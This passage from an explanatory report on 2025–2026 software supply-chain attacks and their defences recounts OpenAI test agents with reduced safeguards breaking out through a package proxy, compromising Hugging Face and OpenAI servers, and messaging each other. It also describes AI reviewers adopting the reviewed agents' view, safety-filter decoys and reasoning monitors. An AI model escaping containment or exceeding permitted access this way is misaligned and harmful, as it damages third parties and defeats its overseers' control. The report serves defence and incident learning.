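Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says Hugging Face's defences blocked many of the agents' early attempts over several days, but nobody followed up the alerts. noze says the company's systems failed to connect the signals. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, says the systems did connect the signals but did not rate the alert as serious enough to page the staff on call. Hatagale's version fits better with Hugging Face's statement that the combination of signals exposed the attack.

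None of these accounts gives the time of the first alert, so it is unclear how long people took to respond. The agents' first command ran on a Saturday afternoon, and their last recorded action came on Monday, about 46 hours later.

OpenAI had more warning. Its staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. On 5 July they found a serious compromise, but they resumed testing two days later, and the agents were back on the internet within a day. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not realize at the time how significant the agents' messages to each other were. People had seen the evidence and misjudged it, so the agents' speed does not explain these delays.

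The agents kept running at OpenAI after Hugging Face cut them off. On 19 July, they took administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own servers. About five and a half hours passed between the alert that day and action on it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

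### Reading 17,600 actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, including their preparations outside its systems. That is one every 22 seconds on average, and one every 11 seconds on 11 July, the busiest day. At a minute each, a person would need 293 hours to read them.

Most of the actions failed or achieved nothing. Hatagale counts only 56 that sent out stolen data. An investigator who read 100 actions at random would have had about a 27 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 56. But the failed attempts gave Hugging Face many chances to notice the attack. A careful human intruder would have made fewer mistakes and set off fewer alarms.

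Hugging Face already used language models to sort its security alerts, and it used others to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the reconstruction took hours instead of days. The investigators first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack code. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They ran it on their own servers, so they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

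The agents had disguised much of their data, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators recovered after GLM-5.2 helped decode it. If Hugging Face had relied on that search to decide which credentials to replace, it could have left many stolen ones working, as Aqua Security did after the first Trivy breach.

Other people could also have used those credentials, because the agents stored some of their stolen files in public repositories. The security company HiddenLayer found two of these repositories during the attack and retrieved 510 of the 547 items it had catalogued, according to its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*.

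AI analysis can also be expensive and wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI. They spent about $400,000 in six days on AI agents to read the transcripts, according to breached.company. The reviewing agents were often unreliable and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing.

Defenders can also use the safeguards that hindered Hugging Face. The security company Tracebit planted decoy secrets containing text that triggers an AI model's safety filters, so that an attacking agent would stop when it read one. In 152 simulated attacks with five models, a single decoy reduced how often the agent gained administrator access from 57 to 5 per cent, according to tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis*. The decoys would probably have worked less well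 against OpenAI's agents, which were running with reduced safeguards.

### What changed afterwards

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. It advises other companies to choose and test a self-hosted model before an incident, in case commercial models refuse to help.

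OpenAI removed the package proxy from its research environment, restricted outbound connections and stopped all work with the research model. It also expanded its use of AI systems that check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made that judgement in hindsight, and similar monitors missed the PyPI incident when Anthropic tested them on it.

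An earlier alert would not have helped if people had again decided to let the test run. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so this rule would have required staff to pause the test if the alert had counted as serious. OpenAI is also working on a system that stops a test automatically if nobody responds.

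## What the cases share, and which defences would have stopped them

Outsiders noticed most of these attacks before the projects did. The table measures detection time from the first malicious release or action to the first known alert or report. Where nobody has published an exact time, it gives an upper limit.

| Case | Step attacked | Who or what the attacker deceived | Automation | Time to detection | Who noticed | Damage |
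|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz Utils, 2024 | Review and release | A maintainer, then Linux packagers | Almost none | 34 days | A database developer | Two backdoored releases, no known use |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | Publication | npm, with stolen tokens | Worm | About 3 hours | A security company | 796 infected packages |
| hackerbot-claw, February 2026 | Builds | Workflows that ran outsiders' code | A person with AI tools, possibly an agent | 33 seconds at Datadog | Datadog's AI detector | Serious only at Trivy |
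| Cline, February 2026 | Triage and builds | Probably an AI triage bot | Unknown | Up to 8 hours | Unclear | About 4,000 downloads of an unwanted program |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Release and response | Build servers that relied on version tags | Scripts | Under 3 hours | Unclear | Secrets stolen from users' build servers |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publication and response | PyPI, with a stolen password | Scripts | 69 minutes | A user | More than 119,000 downloads |
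| axios, March 2026 | Publication and response | The lead maintainer | Mostly people | About 40 minutes | Outsiders | Malware available for about 3 hours |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Builds | The release workflow | Prepared code | 6 minutes | A security company | 84 malicious versions |
| mlflow-ui, July 2026 | Registry moderation | A malware scanner | AI agent | Within 18 minutes | PyPI or an outside expert | Break-in at a security company |
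| AISI test, July 2026 | Review | Nobody, in the end | AI agent | Within 34.5 hours | A student | No known victims |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Data processing and response | A server that processed datasets | AI agents | Up to 58 hours | Hugging Face | Administrator access, stolen credentials |
| curl, 2025–2026 | Response | Nobody | People with AI tools | Does not apply | The maintainers | Months of the maintainers' time |

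Most of these attacks worked because a check that handled untrusted input had more access than was safe. Trivy's workflow ran code from strangers' pull requests while it had access to a token for all of Aqua's open-source projects. Cline's triage bot read strangers' bug reports and could write to the cache that the release workflow used. The hacked security company's scanner installed unknown packages on a system that exposed real credentials. Programmers call a program like this a confused deputy, because an outsider can get it to use its permissions on the outsider's behalf.

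The same pattern appears in an attack on the Ruby registry on 11 May 2026, the day of the TanStack attack. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) describes how AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to the registry. The agents ran their own code on RubyDoc.info, a documentation site that processes packages automatically. They also tried to steal users' keys through a flaw in the registry, but it is unknown whether they succeeded. Kitts and colleagues believe the agents belonged to OpenAI. They based this on the public packages, without access to the models' reasoning, so the attribution is less certain than in the Hugging Face case.

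The xz and axios attackers deceived people with legitimate access into giving it away, so stricter limits on workflows would not have stopped either attack. The reports sent to curl were a burden even when they were true, so the harm did not depend on deception.

The mlflow-ui, AISI and Hugging Face cases are the only ones in which an AI agent clearly chose its own steps. All three began as tests in which people had switched off the models' usual safeguards. The worms and the attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM and axios relied mainly on stolen credentials and ordinary scripts. Most of the defences below work equally well against either kind of attacker. For example, neither a worm nor an agent can steal secrets from a build server that holds none.

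### Protecting the build server

Pinning workflow components to commit hashes would have protected most of the projects that used Trivy's component when the attacker moved its version tags. Pinning does not protect a project whose own workflow runs a stranger's code, as at awesome-go and TanStack. It also keeps out fixes, including GitHub's safer version of `actions/checkout`, until someone updates the hash. A lone maintainer can leave the updates to a bot, but k8gb's bot proposed the malicious hash. It is safer if the bot waits a few days before proposing an update.

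Narrow workflow permissions probably achieve the most for the least effort. hackerbot-claw ran code at Datadog and Trivy, but at Datadog the attacker could only add a harmless branch. Robinson recommends giving workflows read-only access by default and separating workflows that test outsiders' code from those that publish releases. For a lone maintainer, this mostly means editing a few files once. GitHub says that since June 2026, project owners have also been able to set a policy on who may start workflows and which triggers are allowed.

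At TanStack, a job with a read-only token could still write to the shared cache, because the token's permissions did not cover it. Isolated builds close this gap. SLSA recommends that build platforms separate caches according to everything that goes into a build, so that a stranger's pull request and an official release would not share one. A lone maintainer, who can't redesign GitHub's build service, can turn off caching in the release workflow, as Cline did, and accept slower releases. Isolation does not help if the build itself downloads an infected dependency, as Postman's did. GitHub's route to the higher SLSA level also requires projects to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

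Limits on outgoing connections make it harder to send out stolen secrets. A build server that could reach only approved addresses would have blocked the Trivy malware from contacting the web address that misspelled Aqua's name. But the Shai-Hulud worms posted secrets on GitHub, which most of these builds need to reach. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they broke out through the package proxy they were allowed to use. The maintainer also has to update the list of approved addresses whenever a tool starts downloading from a new one. In July 2026 GitHub was testing a firewall for its build servers that recorded outgoing connections but could not yet block them.

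### Rebuilding from source

Homebrew's users avoided the malicious Trivy release because Homebrew compiled the program from its clean public source. An independent rebuilder offers the same protection for other packages and, if the build is reproducible, can compare its copy with the official one.

This comparison would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM and TanStack packages, because their malware was not in the public source. It would have exposed the altered xz archive only if the rebuilder had started from the repository. It would not have helped if myNetwork's maintainer had merged the AI agent's pull request, since both builds would then have contained the malware.

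Making a build reproducible can be a lot of work for a lone maintainer, who has to pin the version of every tool and remove details such as timestamps. This is usually easier for a small JavaScript library than for a large compiled program. Somebody else then has to run the second build and publish the result. Few organizations can check every package they depend on, so SLSA suggests relying on a trusted verifier to do the checks and publish a signed summary.

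### A second reviewer

A required second reviewer would have made it harder for Jia Tan to add the malicious test files to xz. It would not have stopped the altered build script, which was only in the release archive. The rule also has to specify who counts as a reviewer. In the AISI test, the agent's second account praised the change, but that praise would not have counted under a rule requiring approval from another maintainer.

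On 1 June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish infected npm packages. Unit 42 counted at least 32 of them, with about 80,000 weekly downloads in total. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker got around the review rule on the protected main branch by putting a fake release workflow on temporary branches. npm accepted the packages through trusted publishing, and they carried valid provenance attestations.

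The attacker gave the fake workflow the same filename as the real one. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* points out that npm, by default, checks the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch, so anyone who can push a branch can create a file with the right name. Maintainers can close this gap by linking trusted publishing to a GitHub environment, a group of settings that can restrict releases to the main branch. This restriction would not have stopped the TanStack attack, which came through the main branch.

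A lone maintainer cannot adopt a second-reviewer rule without finding another maintainer. About half of the most downloaded npm packages have only one. Recruiting someone in a hurry is risky, since that is roughly what the accounts pressing Lasse Collin wanted him to do.

### Human approval before publication

A lone maintainer can, however, use npm's staged publishing to hold each release until they approve it. A worm with only a stolen upload token could then submit a release but not publish it.

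TanStack's maintainers might have approved the malicious versions as routine releases, but npm has since made that mistake less likely. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can now approve a staged package only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. An outside scanner flagged the TanStack packages within six minutes, so a similar scan could have finished before anyone approved them.

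Approval does not help if the attacker is a maintainer, like Jia Tan, or controls a maintainer's computer, as at axios. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) made a similar objection to trusted publishing after the axios attack. Approval also adds a login to every release, which is a small burden for the date library but a larger one for a project that publishes every night.

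The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, calls publishing from a maintainer's own computer with a strong second login factor the most secure option today. It recommends this for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. This avoids attacks on the build server, but security then depends entirely on the maintainer's computer, which is what the axios attacker took over. Staged publishing seems the better default for a project that already has a release workflow, especially if the maintainer approves releases from a different device.

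### Blocking install scripts

Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, would have blocked the install scripts used by the Shai-Hulud worms and the unauthorised Cline release. It also blocks dependencies fetched directly from a code repository unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). The TanStack attacker used such a dependency to start the malware.

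The malicious LiteLLM and agent-framework packages ran whenever Python started, so blocking npm's install scripts would not have affected them. The block also does not stop malware in the body of a JavaScript package. Most lone maintainers don't have to do anything, but those whose packages need a script to compile something have to explain to users why they should approve the script. The block protects only people who have installed the new version of npm, and some older projects will stop building until someone approves the scripts they need.

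### Waiting seven days before installing

Users can also protect themselves by waiting until a release is, say, seven days old before installing it. The table shows how this rule would have worked in some of the earlier cases and in an attack on chalk, debug and other popular npm packages in September 2025. The times for that attack and the one on Nx come from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* and from Datadog Security Labs.

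| Malicious release | Time available | Would a user who waits seven days install it? |
|---|---:|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | No |
| chalk and debug | About 2 hours | No |
| LiteLLM | About 2.5 hours | No |
| axios | About 3 hours | No |
| Nx | About 4 hours | No |
| Postman's infected packages | Nearly 11 hours | No |
| xz Utils 5.6.0 | 34 days | Yes |

A seven-day wait is about fifteen times as long as the Postman packages were available. A three-day wait would have avoided the same releases. Datadog Security Labs calculates that even 12 hours would have been enough for axios and Nx, though that is only about an hour longer than the Postman packages were available.

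Someone who waited seven days after its release to install the backdoored version of xz would have installed it on 2 March 2024, 27 days before Freund's warning. A user would have had to wait about five weeks to avoid it. Even that wait would not have protected users from the credential-stealing package that stayed on PyPI for more than three years.

Waiting also failed to protect workflows that referred to Trivy's component by version tag. The attacker put new code behind old version numbers, so a check of the version's age would have found nothing unusual. Hash pinning and a waiting period work best together, because pinning prevents this substitution and waiting reduces the chance that the next pinned hash is malicious.

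The main drawback of waiting is that genuine fixes arrive later. Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait, but only if someone has published an advisory. If a maintainer fixes a vulnerability without one, users who wait stay exposed for another week. A lone maintainer can set up the wait with only a line or two of settings.

Most JavaScript installers can now be set to wait before installing a new release. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that five of them added this feature within six months. npm added it in February 2026 but left it off by default, whereas pnpm has refused releases less than 24 hours old by default since April. Dependabot added an optional delay in July 2025, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), and made a three-day delay the default a year later. But Dependabot delays only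 the updates it proposes, so a build without a lockfile can still fetch a release that is minutes old, as Postman's did.

AI coding agents make the installer's delay setting more important. Bloom Security estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). A person might hesitate over a version published ten minutes ago, but an agent may install it without asking. A delay built into the installer blocks that version whether a person or an agent runs the install.

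### Will anyone find the malware if everybody waits?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait rely on others to install a bad release first and discover the problem. If everyone waited, nobody would be left to discover it. The person who wrote an early proposal for waiting periods replied in a forum thread posted by carlana. They accepted the term "free-riding", but said that people who wait mainly rely on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. They gave Trivy and LiteLLM as examples.

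The reply is mostly right. Scanners flagged the TanStack packages within six minutes and agent-framework within three, and would have done so even if no user had installed them. LiteLLM is a poor example of this, because the first known reports came from a user and from an engineer whose laptop had crashed.

The objection is stronger for malware that people notice only when they use it, like the xz backdoor. If everyone had waited a week to install xz, Freund would probably have found the backdoor a week later. Users would have been exposed for just as long, so the delay would not have helped them or made the attack worse.

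Attackers could also adapt by writing malware that stays inactive until the waiting period ends, as Datadog Security Labs warns. A scanner that reads the code might still find it, but one that only runs the package for a few minutes could miss it. Waiting periods therefore work best when scanners are good and registries act on their warnings.

### New rules at npm, PyPI and GitHub

Since June 2026, npm has frozen important accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a login recovery code. The account cannot publish during this time, which gives the real owner a chance to recover it. Some programmers quoted in InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) thought three days was too short, since a maintainer might be ill or travelling.

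One of them, lrvick, described paying eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author. Whoever owns such a domain can receive the author's password-reset messages. A longer freeze would not help much, because the author no longer receives email at that address. In 2025, PyPI began checking for expired domains and stopped treating addresses at those domains as verified.

lrvick would prefer authors to sign their packages with their own keys, which npm has declined to support for a decade. Another programmer, acdha, replied that a compromised build system would sign malware as well. This is true if the key is on the build server. If the author kept it elsewhere, users who checked signatures could have rejected the malicious TanStack and LiteLLM packages. But Jia Tan was entitled to sign xz releases, and the axios attacker might have been able to use any key on the maintainer's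 computer. A lone maintainer would also have to protect the key for years and have a plan for losing it.

npm is also phasing out its most dangerous tokens. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set mid-November 2025 as the date for revoking its older "classic" tokens. Some newer tokens can still publish without a second login, and these are the ones ChainDrop looked for. npm aims to stop them from publishing directly in January 2027.

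Projects that cannot yet use trusted publishing can switch to a token that can submit packages for approval but not publish them directly, which GitHub introduced in *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026). A thief could still use the token to, for example, mark good versions as deprecated or change which existing version users receive by default.

Adoption is uneven. InfoQ observes that the moderate protections are applied automatically, while the strongest, trusted publishing and staged publishing, remain optional. A commenter quoted in another InfoQ article (2026) said that staged publishing helps only "if maintainers actually use it". Tens of thousands of PyPI projects still stored publishing tokens or used workflow components without a fixed hash when Nesbitt counted them earlier in 2026.

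GitHub's default block on the `pull_request_target` trigger, announced for 2 December 2026, may therefore do more than another optional setting, because it also applies to maintainers who never read security advice. It will also break some legitimate workflows, and a maintainer in a hurry might restore the old behaviour without fixing the flaw.

### The trusted publishing flaw of October 2026

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that some projects had made themselves easier to attack by setting up trusted publishing. Its researchers had found a way to publish new versions of other people's npm packages without stealing any credentials. Bloom counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over a million downloads a month between them.

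Suppose the date library's maintainers configure npm to trust `release.yml` in a repository called `dates/library`, but keep publishing with their old token. They later rename the repository, which can make the old name available. An attacker creates a repository under that name, adds a file called `release.yml`, and runs it. GitHub issues a genuine identity token for the workflow. The repository name and filename match the trusted ones, so npm lets the attacker publish a new version of the library.

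GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, independent of its name, and the identity token includes this number. But npm did not check it until the project had published through trusted publishing. Bloom's researcher Golan Myers compared npm's check to a lock that opens for whoever moves into a house after its owner has left, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Only projects that had turned on trusted publishing but never used it were at risk.

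Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package and repositories. The malicious release would carry a valid provenance attestation naming the attacker's repository, which would have the same name as the one the maintainers registered. A user who checked only the name would probably see nothing wrong. GitHub blocks reuse of some popular repositories' names, but Bloom says it counted only repositories whose names an attacker could claim.

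Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later messages. On 2 October GitHub announced that a new trusted publishing arrangement would expire after 48 hours unless the project used it to publish. The first successful release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent number.

GitHub told Help Net Security that it had worked to validate the report and ship fixes, and that the change limits the risk when a repository name gets a new owner. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say in its statement whether npm also uses the permanent number for arrangements that had published before the change. Myers said nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. Maintainers should delete any arrangement they don't use, which has no downside and works regardless of how npm treats older ones.

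Trusted publishing is still safer than storing a token that works from any machine. But Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that attackers again published a malicious npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance in September 2026. This was at least the third such case in five months, after Red Hat and TanStack.

### Warnings and the duty to report

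A warning channel outside the project can shorten an attack, though it does not prevent one. The attackers at Trivy, LiteLLM and axios could suppress reports only on the projects' own pages. A lone maintainer can set up a separate mailing list or a simple web page in an hour or so. The channel helps only if users already know where to look, so the project's documentation has to mention it beforehand.

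In the European Union, some organizations now also have a legal duty to report. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its reporting rules apply from 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security, including those that could put malicious code into the product or onto users' systems.

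| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the problem |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of the problem |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification |

The reports go through a shared platform to a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

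Under the Act, a company that sells an app containing the date library counts as the app's manufacturer, but an unpaid volunteer who publishes the library without making a business of it is not a manufacturer and has no duty to report. Lighter rules apply to open-source software stewards, which are organizations, such as some foundations, that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. They must report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop, and severe incidents affecting the systems they provide for that work. Regulators cannot fine stewards for breaking the Act's rules.

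The 24-hour deadline is too long to stop most of the attacks in this section's first table. The malicious LiteLLM and axios versions were gone within about three hours, so a manufacturer could have met the deadline long after the downloads stopped. The reports are more useful for finding victims and replacing stolen credentials. They could also lead companies with a legal deadline to send a lone maintainer many questions at once, even though the maintainer has no such deadline.
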